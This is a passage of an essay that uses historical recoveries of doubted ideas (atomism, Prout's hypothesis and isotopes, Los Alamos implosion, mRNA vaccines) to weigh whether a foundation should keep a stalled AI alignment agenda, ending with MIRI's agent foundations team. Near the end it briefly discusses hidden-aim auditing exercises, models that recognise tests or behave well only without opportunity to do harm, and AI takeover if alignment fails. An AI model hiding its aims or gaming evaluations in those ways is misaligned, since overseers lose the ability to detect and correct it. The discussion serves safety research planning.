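| Counting from | Years to Ostwald's concession (1908) | Years to the first Solvay physics conference (1911) |
|---|---|---|
| Dalton's book, 1808 | 100 | 103 |
| Maxwell's kinetic theory, 1859 | 49 | 52 |
| The theory's last run of successes, about 1885 | 23 | 26 |
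| Ostwald's attack at Lübeck, 1895 | 13 | 16 |

Atomism took some 15 years to recover from its low point, which is short enough to matter even on some of the AI timelines above. Counting from the low point shows how long an idea's supporters had to hold out, which is closer to what a foundation wants to know about a stalled agenda than how long the idea took to mature from its origin.

This history offers limited comfort, for two reasons. First, the low point is clear only in hindsight, and a patron who started to worry in 1885 would have waited 23 years for the recovery. Second, the atomists of 1895 already had reliable atomic weights, a developed kinetic theory and the finding that dissolved substances obey the gas laws, all of which Einstein and Perrin used. An alignment agenda that stalls after four years has much less to build on.

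The last delay could probably have been shorter. Once Einstein's formula existed, several people tested it within about three years. Oseen (1926), in *Award ceremony speech*, credited the first test to a German physicist named Seddig and noted that The Svedberg took up the problem at the same time as Perrin. So one thing missing before 1905 was a theoretical result. But Perrin's experiment on height relied on the gas law for solutions, which dates from the 1880s, rather than on Einstein's formula. It also took resin, a centrifuge and a lot of patience. Someone could perhaps have done it ten or fifteen years earlier. If so, that part of the delay came from too little work.

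We can learn little from atomism about reviving dormant ideas, though, because it was never dormant. Organic chemists drew structural formulas every day throughout the 1890s, whatever they thought the symbols stood for. Other scientists used atoms to explain how salts conduct electricity in solution and why spectral lines have a certain width, and in 1897 J. J. Thomson's experiments on cathode rays gave strong evidence for the electron. Boltzmann did fear that his own field, gas theory, would be abandoned. In the preface to the second volume of his lectures on the subject (1898), he hoped the book would leave people with less to rediscover when the theory came back. But it never needed reviving, because he and others kept working on it.

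### Waterston's manuscript

One piece of atomist work did lie dormant. In 1845 John James Waterston, a Scottish engineer who taught naval cadets in Bombay, sent the Royal Society in London a paper that derived the behaviour of gases from colliding molecules. It included much of what Maxwell published more than a decade later. The paper had mistakes, including a numerical error in the ratio of specific heats, but it also contained the first statement of how molecules of different weights share kinetic energy.

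One referee called Waterston's paper "nothing but nonsense", and the other thought its basic assumption an unsatisfactory foundation for a mathematical theory. The Society declined to print the paper and, under its rules, kept the manuscript. Waterston had made no copy. *Every cloud* (Bushell, 2023) recounts that the Society offered to have one made at his expense. He circulated a twelve-page outline instead and mentioned the work in later papers. The astronomer John Herschel noted on a copy of Waterston's *On the physics of media* addressed to him that he had written a reply but could not send it, because Waterston had given no address except "London".

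The German physicist August Krönig revived the kinetic theory in 1856, and Rudolf Clausius and Maxwell soon took it much further. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Waterston, John James* (2008), Krönig may have drawn on a published abstract of Waterston's ideas. If so, that short journal notice did more for the theory than the full manuscript. In 1876 a correspondent told Maxwell about Waterston's early work, but Maxwell apparently took no interest. Waterston died in 1883. In 1891 Lord Rayleigh, then secretary of the Royal Society, found a reference to the manuscript in one of Waterston's published papers. He easily retrieved it from the archive and had it printed in 1892.

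Rayleigh thought that publication in 1845 would have advanced the subject by ten or fifteen years. His estimate covers only the kinetic theory. Atoms might not have been accepted any sooner, since Perrin's proof also depended on later work on solutions. The manuscript could have saved other people work only until about 1860, and in those years hardly anyone who might have used it knew what it contained. After 47 years in the archive it was still intact, but it was of interest mainly to historians.

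## Prout's hypothesis: from whole-number weights to isotopes

Dalton thought that atoms had no parts and that each element had its own kind of atom. William Prout, an English physician, suggested in two anonymous papers of 1815 and 1816 that all elements might share a common material. The historian William Brock distinguishes two claims that Prout made. The multiples hypothesis holds that every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. The protyle hypothesis (from the Greek for "first matter") holds that hydrogen is the material from which the other elements are built. If atoms are clusters of hydrogen, and clustering does not change the total weight, the multiples hypothesis follows.

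Prout's best argument came from the densities of gases. Hydrogen was too light to weigh accurately, so he calculated its density from those of ammonia and nitrogen, knowing that three volumes of hydrogen and one of nitrogen form two of ammonia. On a scale where air is 1, he put ammonia at 0.5902 and nitrogen at 0.9722, so hydrogen was (2 × 0.5902 − 0.9722) ÷ 3 = 0.0694. By this value, nitrogen was 14 times as dense as hydrogen, and oxygen 16 times.

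His other numbers were weaker. The measured density of hydrogen chloride gas implied a weight of about 35.8 for chlorine. Prout raised the measurement by 0.5%, because he thought earlier experimenters had made a similar error with other gases, and got exactly 36. The notes to *Prime Matter*, a chapter of the online anthology Elements and Atoms, point out that a 1% error in his potassium analysis would allow any weight from 39 to 41. The data were too rough to support or refute the multiples hypothesis.

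### Better measurements

Thomas Thomson, who edited the journal that printed Prout's papers, published a book of analyses in 1825 that seemed to confirm Prout's hypothesis. Berzelius, whose own atomic weights did not fit the hypothesis, wrote that the kindest thing Thomson's contemporaries could do was to forget the book. In 1833 Edward Turner, working at the request of the British Association, also found against Prout. The hypothesis partly recovered in 1839–40, when Jean-Baptiste Dumas and his student Jean Stas measured carbon again and got a figure that agreed with Prout's.

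Chlorine's atomic weight never came out as a whole number. Jean Charles de Marignac, a chemist in Geneva, put it close to 35.5 in the early 1840s and suggested that the true unit might be half a hydrogen atom. In 1857 Dumas also allowed quarters of a hydrogen atom. These changes fit Lakatos's description of a degenerating programme, because they accommodated misfits that chemists already knew about. They also made the hypothesis easier to satisfy, since no number can be more than 0.125 from a multiple of a quarter.

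Stas spent years trying to settle whether Prout was right. In *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860), he recalled that he began with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's principle. He ended by calling it a pure illusion. His weights and Marignac's earlier ones are below, on the scale then in use, where hydrogen is about 1.

| Element | Stas, 1860 | Marignac, 1840s | Prout's supporters |
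|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 14.04 | 14.02 | 14 |
| Sodium | 23.05 | | 23 |
| Chlorine | 35.46 | 35.456 | 35.5 |
| Potassium | 39.13 | 39.115 | 39 |
| Silver | 107.943 | 107.921 | 108 |

The misfits look small, but most of them were six to eight times as large as the widest disagreement among Stas's repeated experiments.

### Two early guesses

Marignac replied within the year. In his commentary, *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights by J. S. Stas*, he accepted the experiments and correctly predicted that still better ones would bring the weights no closer to Prout's numbers. But he doubted that compounds always contain their elements in exact proportion, and he thought the weights were too close to Prout's numbers to be a coincidence. They differed from the nearest whole or half number by an average of 0.056, compared with the 0.125 expected if the weights were scattered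 at random.

He thought Prout's law might resemble the gas laws, which describe real gases only approximately because other effects interfere. He suggested that whatever binds the primordial atoms into a group might also change how gravity acts on them, so that the group does not weigh exactly as much as its parts. He attached importance to this idea only as an example of how deviations from the law might be explained.

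In 1886 the English chemist William Crookes guessed instead that an atomic weight is an average. He told the British Association that calcium's weight of 40 might come from a mixture in which most atoms weigh 40, a few weigh 39 or 41, and fewer still weigh 38 or 42. Crookes thought chemists could test this, and he used repeated precipitation to split yttria, a rare earth, into portions that glowed with different spectra. Other chemists later showed that he had separated ordinary elements that nobody had yet told apart. His idea lost its only experimental support, although it was largely correct.

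### Why more chemistry could not help

Natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with masses close to 35 and 37. Both have the same nuclear charge and therefore the same arrangement of electrons, which determines how an atom reacts. Purifying a chlorine compound therefore leaves their proportions almost unchanged. Stas's extra care gave him a more exact value for the average, which is not a whole number. Frederick Soddy, the chemist who later named such atoms isotopes, compared this work to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

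Physical methods could separate the two kinds in principle. Light molecules diffuse faster than heavy ones, with speed inversely proportional to the square root of mass. For hydrogen chloride made with the two kinds of chlorine, the lighter molecules diffuse √(38/36) times as fast as the heavier ones, a difference of under 3%, so one pass through a porous barrier changes the mixture very little. In 1871 Maxwell argued that if hydrogen molecules differed in mass, chemists would be able to separate them, and since they could not, the molecules must all be alike. Aston (1922), in *Isotopes*, wrote that such arguments had proved lamentably weak, because even atoms that differ by 10% in weight are extremely hard to separate.

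### Isotopes

Radioactivity gave chemists a way to tell atoms apart without separating them. In 1906 Bertram Boltwood at Yale found that once he mixed ionium, a newly discovered radioactive substance, with thorium, no chemical process could separate them. He knew they were different because they decayed differently. Soddy had the same problem with mesothorium and radium, and in his annual report on radioactivity for 1910 he suggested that any ordinary element might also be such a mixture. If so, there was no reason to expect simple ratios between atomic weights.

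By 1913 Soddy and several others had worked out where each kind of decay moves an atom in the periodic table. An alpha particle carries away two units of charge and four of mass, so an atom that emits one moves back two places. An atom that emits a beta particle moves forward one place and loses almost no mass. An atom that emits one alpha and two betas therefore returns to its original place, four units lighter. According to *Isotopes*, another chapter of Elements and Atoms, more than forty radioactive substances shared just ten places in the table. Soddy called substances in the same place isotopes, from the Greek for "same place".

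Specialists in atomic weights could test the theory on lead. Radium, which comes from uranium, has a weight of 226 and emits five alpha particles, each of weight 4, as it decays to lead, so lead from uranium ores should weigh about 226 − 20 = 206. Thorium weighs 232 and emits six, so its lead should weigh about 208. Ordinary lead weighs 207.2. Within a few years Theodore Richards at Harvard measured 206.08 for lead from a uranium mineral, and Otto Hönigschmid in Vienna measured 207.9 for lead from a thorium mineral.

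Evidence that a light element could have isotopes came from J. J. Thomson's laboratory in Cambridge. Thomson sent charged atoms through electric and magnetic fields onto a photographic plate, where atoms of the same mass and charge but different speeds fell along a single parabola. In 1912 neon gave a strong curve at mass 20 and a faint one at 22. Thomson's assistant, Francis Aston, partly separated the lighter and heavier atoms by diffusion, enough to change the gas's density. In 1919 Aston built the mass spectrograph, whose fields focused atoms of the same mass into a narrow line whatever their speed. On a scale where oxygen is 16, every atom whose mass he could measure well, except hydrogen, had a whole-number mass to about one part in a thousand.

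About 76% of chlorine atoms have mass 35 and 24% have mass 37, which gives an average of 0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 = 35.48. This is slightly too high because the atoms weigh a little less than whole numbers. The modern masses of 34.97 and 36.97 give 35.45, the accepted atomic weight. Some of the near-whole weights that had encouraged Prout's supporters turned out to be coincidences. Bromine's weight of 79.92 is close to 80, but Aston found only bromine atoms of mass 79 and 81.

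### How much of Prout's hypothesis survived

Prout's exact claim, that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's, was false. Hydrogen weighs 1.008 on the scale that makes the other weights nearly whole. If hydrogen is set to 1, as in his papers, oxygen weighs 15.87 and the lighter chlorine isotope about 34.7.

The shortfall arises because particles lose mass as energy when they bind in a nucleus. A helium atom weighs about 0.7% less than four hydrogen atoms, and Aston thought the lost mass could account for the heat of the Sun. Marignac had therefore guessed correctly, about sixty years before anyone confirmed it, that a group can weigh less than its parts, though the cause has nothing to do with gravity.

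The protyle hypothesis did somewhat better. In 1920 Ernest Rutherford proposed the name "proton" for the hydrogen nucleus, from the same Greek word for "first" that Prout had used. By 1921 he and James Chadwick had knocked protons out of six light elements, including nitrogen and aluminium. Aston and his colleagues thought a nucleus consisted of protons and electrons, but Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in 1932 showed that in most elements at least half of the nuclear particles are not hydrogen nuclei.

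### How Lakatos used the case

Lakatos needed an example of a programme that survives a mass of counter-evidence and ends in success. In the fuller version of his essay, printed in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Lakatos writes that Prout knew about the anomalies and blamed impure samples. In his account, Prout's supporters set out to overturn the chemistry of purification and discredited one accepted technique after another. Stas gave up in frustration, but Marignac carried on. Lakatos concluded that "there never was any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme".

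A footnote states that this is a reconstruction. The real Prout denied that there were any anomalies and gave chlorine as exactly 36. Stas does not sound frustrated in his own account either. He had found contradictory results for years, varied his methods until he understood those results, and said that his doubts then disappeared.

Lakatos also treated the outcome as a victory for Prout without mentioning that the exact rule had failed. That omission matters for his verdict on Stas, who had tested the exact rule, including Dumas's smaller units, and was right to reject it. Stas's only mistake was to conclude that the elements have no simple relation by weight.

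The "programme" is also hard to find between the episodes that Lakatos describes. Prout, a doctor, wrote that he lacked the time to pursue some of the measurements. Thomson, Dumas, Marignac and Crookes each took up the idea for a time, sometimes decades apart, and people who rejected it did much of the most careful work. Merz (1906), in *The Atomic View of Nature*, wrote that Stas had disproved the hypothesis, but that an "avowed or tacit belief" in one underlying substance would always accompany chemists' theories of structure. Many chemists seem to have kept the belief without working on it.

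### Whether loyal supporters caused the recovery

The people who discovered isotopes were working on other problems. Boltwood was trying to prove that ionium turns into radium. Soddy recalled in *The Complexity of the Chemical Elements—I*, a lecture printed in Scientific American, that he was trying to work out the chemistry of mesothorium, which others had kept secret for technical reasons. Thomson was studying electrical discharges in gases. None of them needed to believe Prout or to have a colleague who did. Lakatos called the decisive step a side-result of a distant research programme. In the 1968 version of his account, he had blamed Prout's supporters for lacking the courage and imagination to try separating elements with centrifuges, but by 1970 he wrote only that they had lacked the outside stimulus.

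Aston thought that even in a world without radioactive elements, Thomson's method would inevitably have revealed isotopes, although progress would have been extremely slow. Radioactivity and Thomson's method were therefore two routes to the discovery, and neither began with atomic weights.

The supporters still have some claim to credit. Prout's idea gave chemists a reason to measure atomic weights to three or four figures, and Richards and Hönigschmid relied on that skill when they tested lead. The old puzzle about fractional weights was also familiar enough for Soddy to see in 1910 that isotopes would solve it. But Berzelius and Stas did at least as much for accurate measurement as anyone who agreed with Prout, and the puzzle could have stayed in the textbooks without anyone working on it. If every chemist had abandoned the hypothesis in 1860, physicists would probably still have revived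 it at about the time they did.

The recovery lag was 53 years, from Stas's verdict in 1860 to Soddy's isotopes in 1913. The main cause of delay was a missing result from another field. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, 36 years after Stas's verdict, and research on it took another 17 years to reach isotopes. Slow acceptance by the profession added little, since the specialists began confirming the prediction about lead within a year or so.

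Chemists might have shortened the wait by weighing lead from a uranium ore. Richards's uranium lead was 0.54% lighter than ordinary lead, while Stas's two values for lead, obtained from different compounds, had differed by less than 0.01%, so a chemist with Stas's skill could have found the difference in the 1860s. This would have shown that an element's atomic weight can depend on where the sample comes from, though it would not have explained isotopes. But nobody had a reason to compare lead from different sources. A foundation that hired ten more chemists in 1861 to defend Prout would most likely have paid them to purify the same salts again, and they would have changed the measured weight of chlorine only slightly, for example from 35.46 to 35.45.

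## Fast revivals under a deadline: Los Alamos and mRNA vaccines

The physicists building an atomic bomb in 1944 and the companies developing Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had a deadline, whereas nobody needed a measured parallax or a correct weight for chlorine by a particular date. Both groups relied on a method that many of their colleagues had doubted, and both had it working within a year.

### The backup at Los Alamos

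The Manhattan Project was the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and its leaders feared that Germany would finish one first. Its design laboratory opened at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in the spring of 1943 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Most of the staff favoured the gun design, which drew on long experience with artillery, and expected it to work with both uranium and plutonium. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer argued for implosion, a much less familiar design. He presented the first substantial analysis of it in late April 1943, but most of his colleagues were unimpressed. Oppenheimer had doubts too, according to the Nuclear Museum, but he put Neddermeyer in charge of a small group to experiment with it.

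The group grew from five people to about fifty by September 1943. Its division head still gave it a low priority, and a Department of Energy history describes Neddermeyer as working in "relative obscurity". That changed before there was any crisis. In late 1943, suggestions from the mathematician John von Neumann convinced Oppenheimer that the idea was worth more effort, and early in 1944 the project recruited George Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert. In June, Kistiakowsky reported that the implosion team was dysfunctional, and Oppenheimer gave him Neddermeyer's job. Neddermeyer stayed on as an adviser, reportedly embittered.

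Meanwhile, in April 1944, the laboratory had received its first reactor-produced plutonium. Measurements suggested that it would not work in the gun, and further tests up to July gave the same result. On 17 July the project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun. They did not have enough uranium for the gun design, and they still needed a design for the plutonium they would soon have. Oppenheimer redeployed the laboratory within two weeks, according to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), a management study of the project.

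The Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* dates the reorganisation to August, and its staff lists show that implosion now had two divisions, one of them with ten groups. Edwin McMillan, who had been in charge of the gun programme, led one of the ten and Neddermeyer led another. By the spring of 1945 Kistiakowsky had more than 600 people under him, according to the Nuclear Museum. The laboratory tested the implosion bomb successfully on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after the decision to give up the plutonium gun. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki about three weeks later.

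The fast part took twelve months, but it began nearly fifteen months after Neddermeyer's analysis. By then the laboratory had experimental results, some theory and a new leader for the work. Progress before July 1944 had been slow mainly because too little work was done on the idea. Oppenheimer could fix that by moving people who already worked for him, though he could not be sure this would be enough. In August General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, told the army's chief of staff to expect implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. The effort succeeded, but it missed that date.

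Oppenheimer also took precautions in case he had abandoned the wrong design. On 18 July he wrote to Groves that the measurements were new and could have been misinterpreted. He proposed that work on the plutonium gun stop at once, but that for the next month the project remain able to restart it with no more than a month lost. In particular, the project should not permanently lose any essential staff.

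### When parallel research pays

Implosion was only one of the project's backups. The whole plutonium programme had started as a backup for uranium. In May 1942 the project had five competing ways to produce the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, wrote that all five looked equally promising and that dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

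In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson recommended that the US Air Force run parallel projects when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. He published a numerical example in 1961, which *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) re-examines.

The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which tests show whether the design is good or bad. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a bad one another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. If the Air Force builds *n* prototypes at once, they are all bad with probability 0.6ⁿ, and otherwise it develops a good one. Therefore:

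- expected cost in millions of dollars = 10*n* + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ
- expected time in months = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ

The last column below adds a 50-month deadline to Nelson's example. A good design is ready after 40 months and a bad one after 70, so the Air Force succeeds only if at least one prototype is good.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month of waiting | Chance of finishing within 50 months |
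|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 | 40% |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 | 64% |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 | 78% |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 | 87% |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 | 92% |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from developing a bad design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. A hard deadline can justify more than three, depending on how much the Air Force would lose by missing it.

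Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three prototypes in sequence and stops at the first good one, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, which is less than for any number of parallel prototypes. But the expected time rises to 65.7 months. If the Air Force has only 50 months, trying designs in sequence is no better than building one prototype, because a good second design would be ready only after 60 months.

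Nelson's example makes parallel research look more promising than it may be for alignment. It gives each design a 40% chance of being good, but an alignment agenda may have a much lower chance of success. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance, and it takes 60 projects, spread over six periods, to reach a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. A foundation that can afford three such agendas has about a 14% chance of at least one success. Like Nelson's example, that figure assumes that the agendas fail independently. If all three depend on future AI systems resembling today's, they could all fail for the same reason.

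The example also relies on a test that reliably separates good designs from bad ones after 20 months. Without it, the foundation would pay for several prototypes and still have to guess which to develop.

### A bet that lost, and one that came back

The gas centrifuge, a machine for separating two forms of uranium, was one of the methods the project dropped. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* recounts that many scientists at first considered it the best hope, and in November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee rated it further advanced than its main rival. By the autumn of 1942, the experimental machines performed well below predictions and often broke down. On 12 November, the project's Military Policy Committee chose two other methods for full-scale plants and left the centrifuge with limited research support. Groves ended that support in January 1944.

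The centrifuge was still a good idea. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work after the war with fairly minor improvements that used existing engineering techniques, and it became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams failed mainly because they settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. They had also got further than people usually assume. Reed, in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, found from army documents that a full-scale prototype had run at close to production speed by the time the project abandoned the centrifuge.

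Dropping the centrifuge may still have been the right decision, since the project needed material by 1945 and two other methods were further along. The centrifuge did recover, as Lakatos would have hoped, but too late for its first funders. Counting implosion as evidence for tenacity while leaving out the centrifuge would be misleading, because in 1943 both were doubtful projects with limited support.

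Thermal diffusion, another way of separating uranium, is closer to a true revival because the project had rejected it at the start. The physicist Philip Abelson kept developing it for the Navy. In June 1944, when the preferred methods were behind schedule, Oppenheimer suggested using Abelson's process for the first stage of separation and sending its product on to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant, and production began in early 1945. Oppenheimer could propose this only because the Navy had kept funding the method.

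Lenfle uses this episode to criticise the usual theory of parallel research, including Nelson's, in which the approaches are competitors and the question is when to pick a winner. In the summer of 1944 the project's leaders moved staff between approaches, added one they had rejected, and combined methods they had been treating as rivals. On this view, a backup can be valuable even if it could never do the whole job. For example, an alignment method that catches only some kinds of deception might be useful alongside others that miss those kinds. Combining the uranium plants was easy because they all produced the same material, so one plant's output could be fed into another. Alignment agendas may not combine as easily.

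### Thirty years and eleven months

A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine gives the body's cells temporary instructions for making one protein of a virus, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Developers can target a different virus mostly by changing the instructions. In 1990 researchers in Wisconsin injected mRNA into mice and found that the muscle cells made the encoded protein. But mRNA breaks down quickly, and synthetic mRNA caused inflammation, so few funders thought it would ever become a useful medicine.

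Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on mRNA treatments throughout the 1990s. Funders turned down her grant applications, and in 1995 the university demoted her. A few years later she began working with Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to develop a vaccine against HIV. They noticed that immune cells reacted strongly to synthetic mRNA but much less to some kinds of RNA from mammals, whose building blocks carry many small chemical changes. They made mRNA with some of these changes, and in 2005 they reported in the journal *Immunity* that it caused far less inflammation. They later found that cells also made more protein from it.

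Their result attracted little attention at first, but a few companies continued work on the wider method. CureVac and BioNTech started in Germany in 2000 and 2008, and Moderna started in the United States in 2010. Karikó joined BioNTech in 2013. None of these companies had an approved mRNA product by the end of 2019, but by then the effort was hard to call small. Moderna had about 800 employees and had raised some $600 million when it went public in December 2018.

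The vaccines also needed advances from other fields. One was a coating of tiny fat particles that protects RNA and carries it into cells. Other researchers had improved these particles for a different kind of RNA drug, which American regulators first approved in 2018. Researchers working on MERS, a related coronavirus, had also learned by 2017 to hold its spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. More money for Karikó in 1995 might have brought the 2005 discovery forward by several years, but she would still have had to wait for the work on the particles and the protein.

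Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine within three days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines began in July. The Pfizer–BioNTech trial enrolled more than 43,000 people. During the period covered by the analysis, 162 volunteers in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group caught Covid-19. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. American regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December, eleven months after the sequence was published.

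The method reached practical use 30 years after the mouse experiment of 1990 and 15 years after the 2005 paper. Karikó's demotion in 1995 is a reasonable date for its low point, and the recovery from there took 25 years. The eleven months cover only the last application of a method that companies had already tried in people against other diseases.

Governments also backed several vaccines at once. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, supported at least six candidates based on three technologies and ordered doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Some candidates worldwide failed. Merck gave up both of its candidates in January 2021. CureVac, which used mRNA without Karikó and Weissman's chemical changes, reported in June 2021 that its vaccine had prevented only 48% of cases. Its lower dose and the spread of new variants may partly explain why it did worse than the mRNA vaccines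 that used those changes.

### Would alignment have the same advantages?

The final stage of both projects was fast because people agreed on the goal. A bomb had to explode and a vaccine had to prevent illness. Alignment researchers disagree about what would count as success. An agenda with a narrower goal, such as detecting when a model states something it represents internally as false, would be easier to revive quickly because a new team would know what to build.

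Both efforts also had a test that nearly everyone accepted. The desert test produced a result within seconds. The vaccine trials took a few months, and would have taken longer if the virus had been rarer. The nearest equivalent in alignment is probably an exercise in which one team trains a model to have a hidden aim and another team tries to find it. This exercise can show that a method fails, but not that it would find an aim nobody planted or work on a more capable model that recognises the exercise. A model may also behave well in a test only because it had no opportunity to do harm.

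A failed test in 1945 or 2020 would have been bad, but the people running it could have tried again. The final test of an alignment method may be using an AI system that could take over if the method fails, and then there might be no second attempt. Los Alamos faced one question of this kind. Some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a case Ord treats as an early example of managing an existential risk. They could not settle the question by experiment, so they used a fairly well understood theory of nuclear reactions to calculate that it would not happen. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a trained AI system will behave in new situations.

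Money is probably the easiest of the conditions to meet, since AI companies could spend far more on alignment. By Ord's figures, the United States spent over a hundred times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the effort as in the three years before. But Groves and Oppenheimer also had the authority to move people, which Lenfle considers indispensable. The head of an AI company could reassign its own researchers in two weeks, as Oppenheimer did, but no one has the authority to reassign researchers across the whole field.

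The scientists in both cases also knew when to act, because the measurements of 1944 and the virus sequence of 2020 made it clear that the situation had changed. About a year of work still remained at that point. An AI company might get a comparable warning, for instance if its preferred alignment method visibly failed on a new model. If the method failed without anyone noticing, or if the warning came two months before the company built a dangerous system, even a revival as fast as these would be too slow.

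The remaining condition is having people who already know the method. A foundation can do more about this in advance than about the other conditions, though keeping a team together costs money every year. Neddermeyer's first group was smaller than the foundation's team of eight researchers, so a small team can be enough to start from. But by the time the crisis came, the laboratory had enlarged his group about tenfold and given it a new leader, and the mRNA companies employed well over a thousand people before the pandemic. If the foundation cut its agenda to two researchers and waited for an emergency, it would start from much less than either the laboratory or the companies had.

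## Two alignment agendas cut back: agent foundations and full interpretability

Three organisations have already had to decide whether to go on with an agenda like the foundation's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, parted with the team that worked on its mathematical theory of agents in June 2024. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. All three published their reasons, which mix three motives:

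- **Too little time.** The agenda might succeed eventually, but probably not before transformative AI. If the timeline turned out to be longer, that would be a reason to restart it.
- **Poor results.** The work has taught researchers less than they hoped. More time alone would not help much.
- **More urgent uses for the same people.** The agenda may be sound, but the organisation needs its researchers elsewhere. It could resume the work if it hired more of them.

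The argument from the deadline concerns only the first motive. Lakatos and Feyerabend were arguing about the second.

### The aim of agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations want a mathematical theory of agents that reason about the world and act in it. In standard decision theory, an agent lists its options, estimates the value of each and takes the best. This treats the agent as if it were outside the world its choices affect. But a real AI system is a program running on a computer inside that world, and it may be able to reason about its own code.

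The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. A program must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and it keeps whichever it takes. It knows this rule and its own code. To decide, it looks for a proof of what it would get from each choice, and then takes the option with the higher proven value. It should obviously take the ten, but it may not:

1. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0".
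2. Suppose the program finds a proof of *P*. It then takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. It never takes the ten, so the second half is true as well, because in logic "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false.
4. So if the program can prove *P*, *P* is true. The program can work this out from its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and if the program finds it before any other, it takes the five.

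The logic is valid, but it is a mistake to use the logician's "if" for the question "what would happen if I took the ten?" People answer that question by imagining that they take the ten. Agent foundations researchers wanted a definition of "what would happen" that still works for an agent that can prove what it will do.

MIRI hoped that people who understood reasoning at this level could foresee how a very capable system might go wrong, though nobody expected a company to build a program like this one.

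### MIRI parts with its team

MIRI made agent foundations its main work in 2013. In 2017 it shifted most of its effort to research that involved more engineering, while continuing agent foundations on a smaller scale. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". His assessment was of the newer research, not of agent foundations.

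In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would now put policy and public communication first. Harlan Stewart, who had just taken over its newsletter, explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

Five months later, MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported the team's departure. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team and backed it within the organisation, but AI had advanced quickly, and they had come to doubt that this type of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The newsletter praised the team's work. MIRI had considered keeping the researchers, either by changing what they worked on or by making them an independent group that would use MIRI's legal status and raise its own restricted funds,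 as the research group AI Impacts did. MIRI's leaders decided that parting ways made the most sense, but the newsletter did not explain why this was better than making the team independent.

This is the clearest case of the first motive, but it depends on the second more than it seems to. In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and the median answer was nine years away. Agent foundations was about ten years old by then, so by the median estimate it had almost as long again left. Nine more years would be too few only if the first ten had completed less than about half the work. MIRI evidently thought this was the case, because it said the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed.

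The third motive explains what Soares and Yudkowsky did, since they moved on to other priorities. It doesn't explain what happened to the team, because MIRI did not move the theorists into the jobs it was hiring for in communications and technical work on regulation.

The theorists left to continue as independent researchers. They included Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two of the best-known people in the field. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote in August that the first month had passed without a job or a grant, and that it was time to stop worrying and get back to research. The discussions that led to the closure, and later applications, had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of 2024. So MIRI had lost some of the team's output well before it stopped funding the team.

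Of the options MIRI considered, the independent group under its legal umbrella was most like the precautions Oppenheimer took when he stopped work on the plutonium gun. A commenter on the newsletter was helping the researchers find another sponsor and expected this to work for most of them, though they had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. A few other groups were still hiring theorists, including the American sister project of ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation.

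### Why MIRI might have kept it

MIRI was campaigning for a halt to AI development while dropping research that would have needed one. One reader of the newsletter asked what MIRI wanted the halt for. The benefit of a halt is extra time, which somebody has to use to solve the problem.

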